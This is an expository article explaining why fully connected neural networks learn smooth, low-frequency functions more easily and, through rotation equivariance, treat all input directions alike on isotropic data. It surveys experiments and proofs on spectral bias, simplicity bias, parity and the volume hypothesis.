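# Why fully connected networks prefer smooth functions and treat all input directions alike

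## The learner and what makes a function easy to learn

A fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a neural network in which every unit of a layer receives every output of the layer before it. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) introduces it as the simplest model in deep learning, and the transformers behind today's language models contain blocks of the same design. People train such a network on inputs paired with the right outputs so that it will also give good outputs for new inputs. The training needed depends heavily on the function that links inputs to outputs. Slowly varying functions take fewer training steps and fewer examples than rapidly varying ones. If the inputs have no preferred axis, a function that varies along one direction takes exactly as many steps and examples as the same function turned to any other direction.

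### The network and its training

Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in an image. A fully connected network with two hidden layers turns x into one output number f(x) in three steps:

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂)

f(x) = c·h₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable numbers called weights. The lists b₁ and b₂ hold adjustable offsets, usually called bias vectors (unrelated to the inductive bias defined below). The list c holds the weights that combine the entries of h₂ into the output. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the steps would reduce to a single linear map, no matter how many there were. Deeper networks repeat the middle step. The number of entries in h₁ or h₂ is the width of that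 layer.

Each unit of the first layer computes σ(a·x + b), where a is its row of W₁ and a·x is the weighted sum a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … over all d inputs. The input reaches the rest of the network only through these sums. A unit responds to the third pixel alone only if all its other weights happen to be zero.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep-learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. The formula above is the architecture. The data are n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and in the simplest setting a fixed target function f* produces the labels: yᵢ = f*(xᵢ). The task is to make a loss small, for instance the mean squared error

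L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where θ stands for all the weights and offsets together. The learning rule is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L gives how steeply the loss rises as each parameter grows, so each training step moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount scaled by the learning rate η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which makes each step faster to compute but noisier.

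Training usually starts from random weights, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Some randomness is necessary because two units in a layer that began with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training. If all the weights of a first-layer unit have the same variance, the Gaussian also makes the unit's weight vector a equally likely to point in any direction in the input space.

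### Many functions fit the same data

Four training points lie at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with y = x at each. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So do x + sin(πx) and x + 7 sin(πx), because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, and so does the polynomial x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 1.5 these four functions predict 1.5, 0.5, −5.5 and about 2.06. All four fit the training data equally well, so which one a learner returns must depend on something other than the data.

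That ground is the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting a high-order polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows steeply with their order. If the data points lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the penalty makes the fitted function straight or very nearly straight. The high-order terms remain available for data that need them.

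A neural network is at least as flexible. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that networks can fit even random labels with 100% accuracy. The loss above contains no penalty for complicated functions, so the inductive bias must enter some other way. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) attribute the bias to the combination of architecture and training algorithm. They point out that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate a convolutional network, which slides one small filter across an image, but still needs far more examples on some tasks, so the bias can't come from what the network is able to express.

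Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to return their input unchanged, using a single image of a handwritten digit. Infinitely many functions do that for one image, and all the fully connected networks in the experiment fitted it perfectly. On other images, shallow fully connected networks produced something like random noise, while deeper ones tended to give the same output whatever the input. Convolutional networks of up to five layers came close to the identity function.

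Zhang and colleagues proved how a fully connected network with one linear layer, trained on a single image, handles any new image. The network reproduces the part of the new image that lies along the training image and applies its random initial weights to the part perpendicular to it. This happens because each gradient step adds to the weights a term proportional to the training image, and that term has no effect on anything perpendicular to the training image.

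### Directions, profiles and isotropic data

Functions of a single input number differ only in shape. Functions of d inputs can also differ in the directions in which they vary. A unit vector w, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to one, marks a direction, and the projection w·x measures how far the input x lies along it. A single-direction function, also called a ridge function, has the form g(w·x), where the profile g is a function of one variable. For d = 2, its graph looks like a sheet of corrugated iron, rising and falling along w and staying level in the perpendicular direction.

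Such functions are a standard test case in learning theory, where they are called single-index models. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026), for example, assumes Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on x through one hidden direction, and calls the profile a link function. A network with one hidden layer is also a weighted sum of single-direction functions, because each first-layer unit σ(a·x + b) varies only along its weight vector a.

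A rotation turns the input space about the origin without stretching it. It can be written as a d × d matrix R with RᵀR = I. This condition also allows reflections, which don't affect the argument. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, and therefore dot products, so Rx·Rz = x·z. For any two unit vectors w and v, some rotation maps w to v.

Data are isotropic if rotating them doesn't change their distribution. The standard Gaussian is isotropic because its density depends only on the length of x, and so is the uniform distribution on a sphere centered at the origin. For isotropic data, w·x has the same distribution for every unit vector w. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, that distribution is a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Real data are seldom isotropic, and the claim that fully connected networks treat all input directions alike is exact only for data that are.

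### Two pairs of sine functions

Two comparisons serve as test cases. In the direction pair, the functions share a profile and differ in their unit vectors:

sin(w·x) and sin(v·x)

In the frequency pair, they share a direction and differ in their profiles:

sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x)

The claims are that a fully connected network learns two functions that differ only in their input direction equally easily on isotropic data, and that it learns sin(w·x) more easily than sin(5w·x).

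A fully connected network with the usual random start and plain gradient descent gains no advantage when a function depends on only a few of its inputs. For example, let d = 2, w = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then sin(w·x) is sin(x₁), while sin(v·x) is sin(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). The contrast is greater with a thousand inputs, where w can pick out one coordinate while v weighs all thousand equally. The first function is simpler to write down, and a method that looked for the few inputs that matter would find it sooner. The network doesn't benefit from that simplicity because, as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) sketches, neither the random start nor the updates single out an axis.

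What relates the two functions is the rotation R that carries w to v:

sin(v·x) = sin(Rw·x) = sin(w·Rᵀx)

The turned function's value at x is the original function's value at the turned-back input Rᵀx. In the example, x = (1, 2) gives v·x = 2.2, which is also the first coordinate of Rᵀx = (2.2, 0.4). Training runs differ because the initial weights and sampled examples are random, so "equally easy" means that the whole distribution of outcomes is the same for both functions.

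The functions sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x) differ in frequency, and rotating the inputs does not remove that difference. On standard Gaussian data, w·x lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Over that range, sin(w·x) completes less than two thirds of a wave, while sin(5w·x) completes more than three. The best linear function of x explains about 85% of the variance of sin(w·x), but less than a billionth of the variance of sin(5w·x). Their variances are similar, at 0.43 and 0.50, so a weaker signal does not explain why sin(5w·x) is harder to learn.

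The network can represent both sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x). If some setting of the weights gives f(x) ≈ sin(w·x), then multiplying W₁ by five gives f(5x) ≈ sin(5w·x), provided the original approximation holds for inputs five times as large. But sin(5w·x) is harder to learn by training, because networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which is called spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues saw this in a network fitted to a mixture of ten sine waves, and *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives it for uniformly distributed data.

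### Two meanings of "easy"

One way to measure how easy a function is to learn is to fix the network, the data and the learning rate, and count the training updates until the error falls to a chosen level. Another is to count the examples needed, which learning theorists call sample complexity. Li and colleagues define it as the smallest number of examples n for which the trained predictor has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of an unlucky draw of examples or initial weights. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) distinguishes sample complexity from training time as measures of difficulty.

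In the special case where SGD uses one new example per step and never returns to it, the number of steps equals the number of examples. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) analyses this kind of training and notes that reusing examples reduces the number needed. In practice, people nearly always reuse examples when data are scarce.

When a network trains on the same examples repeatedly, its test loss can fall at different rates with training time and with the number of examples. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simplified model of a network whose weights barely move during training. The model splits the target into numbered components. The k-th carries a share of the target proportional to k⁻ᵃ, and the model learns it at a speed proportional to k⁻ᵇ. If training time limits learning, the test loss falls as a power of time with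 exponent (a − 1)/b. If the number of examples limits learning, the test loss falls as a power of that number, with exponent equal to the smaller of a − 1 and 2b.

If a = 2 and b = 2, cutting the loss tenfold takes a hundred times the training time but only ten times the examples. Two targets can also improve at the same rate with more examples but at different rates with more training time. With b = 2, the loss falls as the inverse fourth power of the number of examples for both a = 6 and a = 8. With training time, it falls as the inverse 2.5 power for a = 6 and the inverse 3.5 power for a = 8.

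Parity problems have a much larger gap between the number of examples a learner needs and the computation it needs. Suppose k of n switches control a light, and flipping any one of those k always changes its state. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, along with the state of the light, and has to work out which k matter. (The inputs are corners of a cube, so they are not isotropic, but the lesson about computation still applies.) With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of switches. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong sets left is about 0.02. Twenty examples are therefore almost always enough to determine the right set, but finding it can take a lot of computation. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports the common belief that, once some labels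 are wrong, no method does much better than trying all the sets, a number that grows roughly as nᵏ.

Edelman and colleagues prove a trade-off for gradient descent with a little worst-case noise. For any given chance of success, the product of the numbers of parameters, steps and examples must reach roughly the number of possible sets. Their experiments with fully connected networks agreed qualitatively, since a wider network could succeed with a smaller training set. Comparing how many examples two functions need therefore means little unless the width and the length of training are fixed.

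The functions sin(w·x) and sin(v·x) are equally hard to learn, whether difficulty is measured in training steps or in examples. Rotating the inputs turns one entire learning problem into the other, so the two have the same average error after any number of steps, from any number of examples and at any width. No rotation does this for sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x), because rotations preserve length and 5w is five times as long as w. For that pair, claims about the number of steps needed and claims about the number of examples needed require separate evidence.

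## Smoothness and the evidence that networks favour it

The formulas sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x) differ in length by one character, so by that measure the two functions are almost equally simple, but a network learns sin(w·x) far more easily. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to prefer functions that are simple by some stated measure. Researchers use at least three such measures, and an experiment that supports a bias under one need not support it under the others.

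### Frequency, degree and description length

A Fourier decomposition writes a function as a sum of waves A sin(k·x + φ). The vector k points in the direction in which the wave varies, and its length is the wave's frequency. A is the amplitude, and φ shifts the wave sideways. A function is smooth in this sense if nearly all its amplitude is at low frequencies. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) measure this as the average frequency, weighted by amplitude. A function with amplitude 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 11 scores 2.

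A function can also be split into polynomials of different degrees instead of waves of different frequencies. For standard Gaussian data and a single direction u = w·x, the polynomials are u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and so on, each uncorrelated with all those of lower degree. The variance of any function then splits into shares, one per degree. For sin(w·x), the 85% of the variance that a linear function explains is the share of degree 1. Degree 3 has another 14%, and all higher degrees together have less than 1%. For sin(5w·x), more than nine tenths of the variance is at degrees between 15 and 35. The shares of a fast wave sin(a w·x) centre on degree a², so degree can stand in for frequency.

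Unlike a wave's frequency, the shares also depend on the data. If the Gaussian inputs had a fifth of their usual standard deviation, sin(5w·x) would have exactly the shares that sin(w·x) has on standard inputs.

A function's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers use Lempel–Ziv compression instead. They list the function's outputs in a fixed order, compress the list by building a dictionary of recurring patterns, and take the dictionary's size as the measure of complexity. A list that runs 010101… needs a very small dictionary.

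Rotating the inputs changes neither a function's frequency nor its degree. The frequency vector k rotates but keeps its length, and a cubic polynomial is still cubic in the new coordinates. Rotation can greatly change description length, however, as it does for sin(x₁) and its rotated version.

### Parity and the sharp step

In the random networks that Teney and colleagues examined, the three measures rose and fell together, so those networks cannot be used to tell which one matters. The parity function can help because it has a short program but the highest possible degree. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, and a program that computes it is barely longer than this definition, however large n is. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the bits. The degree of each term is the size of its subset, so the full parity, which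 uses all the bits, is the only term of degree n.

Parity also has the highest possible frequency. With outputs +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, it equals cos(π(x₁ + … + xₙ)), which varies only along the diagonal of the cube. Changing any one bit changes its sign, so a learner that guesses from nearby examples will get it wrong every time.

Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent efficiently learn parities of a small, fixed number of bits, but fail when the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with the input. For the parity of all the bits, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that success depends on how the weights are randomly initialised. A network whose initial weights are each +1 or −1 learns this parity efficiently, but adding Gaussian noise of large enough constant size to those weights prevents it from doing so.

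A first-layer sum suggests why. If a unit's weights a and the d input bits x are all ±1, then a·x = d − 2m, where m is the number of negative products in the sum. Whether m is odd or even determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on a, so every unit's sum encodes the answer from the start. Gaussian weights blur this encoding, and parity's short description then doesn't help.

The sharp step, which is +1 where w·x is positive and −1 where it is negative, is a milder case. It is as easy to describe as parity, but most of it is smooth. On standard Gaussian data, 64% of its variance is at degree 1. The rest falls off slowly with degree, and about 5% still lies above degree 100, where sin(w·x) has almost none. If networks learn low degrees first, they should learn the broad trend of a step early and take a long time to sharpen its edge.

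The ReLU has a kink, so it is smoother than a step but less smooth than a curve without one. Fourier amplitudes fall with frequency k as 1/k for a step and as 1/k² for a kink. Rahaman and colleagues proved that the amplitudes of a ReLU network with d inputs fall as fast as 1/kᵈ⁺¹ in almost every direction, but can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the creases between its linear pieces.

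### Low frequencies come first in training

Rahaman and colleagues also ran the experiment that gave spectral bias its name. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with 5, 10, 15, and so on up to 50 cycles. Training ran for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced points, using every point at every step to avoid sampling noise. The optimizer was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases.

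The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last. It still fitted the slow waves first in a second version, where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. In that version, fitting the fastest wave would have cut the loss a hundred times as much as fitting the slowest.

Their explanation is that a network can only have large amplitudes at high frequencies if its output can change steeply. The sizes of the weights limit this steepness, and gradient descent enlarges the weights gradually. The measured weights did grow as the network learned the faster waves. Later work explains the order in which the network learns the waves through its kernel. According to the summary in *Spectral methods* (2026), training fits patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and patterns with small ones slowly.

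Nobody can compute a full Fourier decomposition for images, as they can for functions on a line, so Rahaman and colleagues tested images indirectly. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of handwritten digit and added a wave to the labels, sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Slow waves worsened the network's performance on fresh images with clean labels. Fast waves, even large ones, barely affected the best performance it reached. The error on clean labels dipped early, when the network had fitted the digits but not yet the wave, then rose as it fitted the wave.

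The relevant frequency is the target's frequency in the input space. In another experiment, they bent the interval into a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to twenty petals. The network received the two coordinates of each point instead of its position along the curve. The targets had 20 to 200 cycles along the curve, and the network learned the high-frequency ones more easily when the flower had more petals. On a curve that winds in and out, a slowly varying function of the two coordinates can rise and fall many times along the curve. Knowing how the labels vary along the data's own shape therefore isn't enough to tell whether a target is hard to learn.

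*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that some high-frequency error often remains even after the loss has stopped falling. It also gives a reason to expect a weaker bias with ReLUs than with smooth activations, namely that kinks let the network represent functions that are not smooth.

Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, disputes that networks always learn low frequencies first. The paper analyses networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs on an ordinary sphere, splitting the error into spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. Zhai concludes that networks tend to learn low frequencies first, but that particular starting weights or distributions of error can reverse the order.

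How much this weakens the evidence depends on how learning speed is measured. Zhai counts the order as reversed if the error in a high-frequency component shrinks by at least as much per unit of time as the error in a low-frequency one. Suppose training removes the low-frequency error at a rate equal to the error left, and the high-frequency error at 0.1 times the error left. If the remaining errors are 0.01 in the low-frequency component and 1 in the high-frequency one, the high-frequency error is falling ten times as quickly, at 0.1 against 0.01. In proportion to the error left, however, the network is still learning the low-frequency component ten times faster. Rahaman and colleagues tracked the fraction of each wave that the network had fitted, so reversals of this kind don't affect their result. The objection is stronger when the hidden weights are trained too. In Zhai's numerical runs,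 training them sometimes preserved the advantage of low frequencies and sometimes made the network learn high ones sooner.

### Random networks are already smooth

Rahaman and colleagues also trained a network to fit waves of 10 to 50 cycles, then shifted all its weights by a small amount in a random direction, repeating this for 100 directions. The fast waves deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones. They inferred that only a small part of the space of weight settings expresses fast waves.

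If that is right, a network with random weights should compute a smooth function before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights for a small network with binary inputs. All the functions that came up frequently had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) offers an intuition for this: each condition that the weights must satisfy to produce a function cuts down the volume of settings that produce it, and complicated functions need more conditions. One of its examples is a single unit with seven input bits and random Gaussian weights. Among the functions that return 1 for exactly half of the 128 inputs, the seven that came up most often each just copied one of the bits. (Bits are not isotropic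 data, so this does not conflict with the equal treatment of all directions.)

Teney and colleagues made the most systematic survey of untrained networks. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, computed each network's output on a grid of points, and applied all three measures to those outputs. They varied the activation, the size of the weights, and the depth, from one layer to six.

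Nearly every random ReLU network was simple, whatever its depth or weight size. In networks with Gaussian, sine or tanh activations (tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or layers were added. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and offset by ten makes its output ten times larger without changing its shape, whereas doing the same to a tanh unit turns a gentle curve into something close to a step.

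Teney and colleagues found that a network's width did not affect the complexity of its functions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while gates that multiply one set of values by another raised it. Layer normalization, which rescales the values entering each activation, removed the effect of weight size on complexity. The team also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice.

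This is compatible with the claim that ReLUs weaken the bias, because the two results measure different things. A tanh network with small weights is smoother than any ReLU network, since it has no kinks and therefore hardly any amplitude at very high frequencies. The ReLU network's advantage is that it stays fairly smooth when the weights are large, as they may become during training.

### How much does training add?

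Tanh networks let researchers vary the bias and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions of seven bits. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 tanh units, and they drew its weights at random a hundred million times for each of several spreads σw, from 1 to 8. Large spreads put the network in the chaotic regime, in which successive layers drive similar inputs further apart.

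At σw = 1, the probability of drawing a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Lempel–Ziv complexity. Because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, a random network's function was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At σw = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complicated functions are so numerous that nearly every draw produced one. An appendix to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the earlier version of the same paper, contains a proof that all functions become equally likely in the fully chaotic limit.

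They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from a thousand random starts for each target. Some 2⁶⁴ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The σw = 1 network did much better than the σw = 8 network on simple targets, but the gap closed as the targets became more complicated, and both did badly on the most complicated ones.

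The random draws also predicted the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m examples. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about one in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this chance by the probability of drawing such a function at random, and the result closely matched the range of complexities that gradient descent produced. In this small system, training behaved much like drawing random networks until one fit the data.

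Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 images of digits and on 5,000 small photographs showed similar patterns. Their errors on new images rose with σw and with depth, both of which make a random tanh network more chaotic.

The volume hypothesis generalises this idea. It holds that, among all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, those that also do well on new data fill far more of the space than those that don't. If so, any method that finds a perfect fit will probably find a good one, and gradient descent explains little of why networks do well on new data. Tests of the hypothesis disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and got worse results than with gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate volumes for larger training sets, and found that typical perfect fits did about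 as well as trained networks, or better.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the number of examples explained the disagreement. They used small image networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so the possible settings could in principle be counted. The smallest network had 75,958 weights. To estimate how many settings reached each level of accuracy, they ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from accuracies it had already visited often. The runs took hundreds of millions of steps, and the longest lasted about 27 days. For the smallest network, the table compares the accuracy on new images of the most common kind of perfect fit with that of gradient descent.

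| Training images | Digits: random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent was ahead by 27 to 30 points with 30 images and by 9 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues found the same general trend in a deeper and a wider network, with exceptions. For example, the lead on digits in the deeper network grew from 8 points with 300 images to 13 with 600. Gradient descent was at least 5 points ahead in every case with 600 images, so the volume of good settings is a large part of the explanation for these networks, but not all of it. The networks had convolutional layers as well as fully connected ones, and their weights were limited to two values, so the exact shares may well differ in other networks.

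### When a smooth function is the wrong answer

Teney and colleagues trained networks on tasks closely related to parity. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when the sum of the list is divided by M, with M = 10, 7 or 4. The smaller M is, the faster the label alternates as the sum grows. A ReLU network solved only the M = 10 version. On the other two, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three if the experimenters multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for targets that alternated faster.

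Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such cases in more than 20 datasets. They let the activation be any curve made of about 50 straight segments, a family that includes the ReLU, and adjusted it in an outer training loop so that networks trained from scratch with it would do well on held-out data.

Searching for a better activation function barely improved image classification. Starting from a ReLU, the search arrived at a slightly rounded version very similar to the GELU, which is already widely used. When the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, new and more irregular activations clearly beat the ReLU. The more accurate networks also computed more complicated functions.

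Ordinary ReLU networks were also weak on tabular data, generally doing worse than decision trees on 16 datasets. Decision trees split the data by checking whether a single column exceeds a threshold. Learned activations closed the gap, and the best results came from applying a separate learned function to each input column before the first layer. The resulting functions had sharp steps along single columns, much like those of a tree. Changing a record's day of the week can change its label abruptly, whereas making a pixel slightly brighter seldom does. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, though, and the plain ReLU network did quite well on some.

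A preference for smooth functions can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature when several predict the label. Teney, Jiang and colleagues combined a digit and a photograph in each image, so that either half predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digits alone, and when only the photographs were informative it did no better than guessing. Changing only the activation function could shift the network's reliance towards either half, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the preference comes from gradient descent alone.

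### Does simplicity explain good predictions?

Many researchers also use this preference to explain why large networks predict well on new data. Wilson, and Mingard and colleagues, argue that a network could fit almost anything, but among the functions that fit the data it tends to learn a simple one, and simple functions generalize. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, accept that the preference may exist but dispute the last step.

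Classical learning theory has a theorem about simplicity, but it concerns a whole class of functions rather than individual ones. If the class can fit only a limited range of label patterns, then with enough examples every function in it has nearly the same error on the training data as on new data. This holds even if every function in the class is complicated. The theorem does not help with large networks, because they can fit random labels and so do not form a limited class in this sense.

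The newer explanation concerns individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for those. They also doubt that an individual function has a definite simplicity, because a different programming language or choice of parameters can make a short description long. The family sin(αx) seems simple because it has only one parameter, α, but some value of α will fit any labels on suitably placed points. They think that using the word "simplicity" makes an assumption about the world look like a result.

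One can still prove something about individual functions by replacing simplicity with probability. Suppose a learner draws random weights until the network fits all m examples. If a single draw has probability p of giving the true function, the learner will need at most about 1/p draws. Each wrong function has only a small chance of fitting all the examples by luck, and with few draws, this is unlikely to happen at all. If p is one in a million, fewer than 200 examples are enough to be 95% sure that the error is below 10%. Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

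The argument works even for a complicated target, provided random networks produce it often. It is not useful for the parity of many bits, which they almost never produce. So Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the explanation needs a further premise, that the functions people want to learn are among those that networks produce readily. This is an empirical premise, which looks sound for image classification but fails for many tabular datasets and for computing remainders.

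The right amount of simplicity also depends on how many examples there are. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as sending the labels, in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the inputs. The message describes a model and then corrects its predictions. The description of a given model has a fixed length, but the corrections get longer as the number of examples grows. To take invented numbers, suppose a crude model takes 100 bits to describe and 0.20 bits per example to correct, and a better one takes 500 and 0.05. The crude model gives the shorter message up to about 2,700 examples, and the better one does after that.

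One experiment tested the compression account on images of digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was below or above 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. A small watermark was a reliable clue within the training data, but using it meant memorizing many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched clues in the order the compression account predicted. With few examples they used the colour. With more they used the shape of the digit, which still works when the colours change. With more still they began using the watermarks, and their predictions became less dependable on images from a different source.

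## Rotational symmetry and the equivalence of input directions

A network that prefers smooth functions could still favor functions that vary along some input directions over others. Rotational invariance, an idea from work on problems where only a few of many inputs are relevant, settles whether it does. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, called a learning method rotationally invariant if its prediction stays the same when the same rotation is applied to all the training inputs and the test input. If the method involves chance, as a network with random initial weights does, the distribution of its predictions has to stay the same. Li and colleagues call this property equivariance, and a learner that has it is rotation-equivariant.

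Ng's list of such methods included multilayer neural networks, provided that their initial weights come from a Gaussian or another distribution that favours no direction. It did not include decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time. Logistic regression, a linear method that predicts the probability of a label, qualifies with an L2 penalty on large weights but not with an L1 penalty. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and rotation doesn't change that sum, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, which gives 1 for (1, 0) and 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8), so it favours weight vectors that lie along an axis.

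Ng compared the L1 and L2 penalties on a problem with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which affected the label. As irrelevant inputs were added, the error hardly changed with the L1 penalty but rose quickly with the L2 penalty, towards the 50% expected from guessing.

### Two training runs, one rotated

Ng stated the claim about networks without proof. Li and colleagues proved it by comparing two training runs.

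Run A trains a network on the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Run B trains the same network on (Rxᵢ, yᵢ), where R is any rotation. If a first-layer unit starts with weight vector a in run A, it starts with Ra in run B. Both runs start with the same offsets and later-layer weights, and use the same learning rate and order of examples.

At the start, each first-layer unit computes the same sum in both runs, because rotations preserve dot products:

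Ra·Rxᵢ = a·xᵢ

The input reaches the rest of the network only through these sums, so all the hidden values, the output and the loss are also the same.

Next comes the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

∇ₐL = Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ

The number sᵢ measures how much the loss changes when the unit's sum for example i changes. It depends on the inputs only through the first-layer sums, so it has the same value in both runs. In run B the gradient is then Σᵢ sᵢRxᵢ = R Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ, which is run A's gradient turned by R. One training step in run B gives

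Ra − ηR∇ₐL = R(a − η∇ₐL)

and this is exactly run A's new weight vector, turned by R. The offsets and the later layers have equal gradients in the two runs and stay equal. After one step the runs are related just as they were at the start, so the same reasoning applies to the second step, the third and every later one. However long training lasts, run B's prediction at Rx equals run A's prediction at x.

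A single linear unit with two inputs illustrates this. Let R be the rotation that takes (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). Run A starts with weights a = (1, 1) and trains on one example, x = (2, 1) with label 2. Run B rotates the weights and the input but keeps the label, so it starts with Ra = (−0.2, 1.4) and trains on Rx = (0.4, 2.2). Both units output 3. For the squared error, the gradient is twice the error times the input, which is (4, 2) in run A and (0.8, 4.4) in run B. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are (0.6, 0.8) in run A and (−0.28, 0.96) in run B, which is R applied to run A's new weights.

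Run B started from specially chosen weights, whereas an ordinary run on the rotated data would draw its own at random. Because the Gaussian distribution of the weights is the same in every direction, Ra is exactly as likely a starting point as a. Run B's start therefore has the same distribution as a fresh random start, so an ordinary run on the rotated data gives predictions at Rx with the same distribution as the predictions at x from an ordinary run on the original data.

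### Equal learning curves on isotropic data

Now let w and v be two unit vectors with v = Rw, and compare the targets g(w·x) and g(v·x) on isotropic data. Suppose someone draws training inputs zᵢ for the second target and labels them g(v·zᵢ). Each zᵢ can be written as Rxᵢ, and because the data are isotropic, the xᵢ have the same distribution as the zᵢ. The labels are

g(v·zᵢ) = g(Rw·Rxᵢ) = g(w·xᵢ)

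A training set for g(v·x) is therefore a training set for g(w·x) with its inputs rotated, and the same holds for the test points. By equivariance, the errors on the two problems have the same distribution, and so the same average, after any number of training steps and with any number of examples.

The argument holds for any width, depth and learning rate. Unlike the kernel-based account of spectral bias, it does not assume that the network's kernel stays fixed. It also covers targets that vary in several directions, because f*(x) and f*(Rᵀx) are related in the same way for any f*.

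In a single run, a network may still learn sin(w·x) faster than sin(v·x), for instance because the initial weight vectors of several units happen to point roughly along w.

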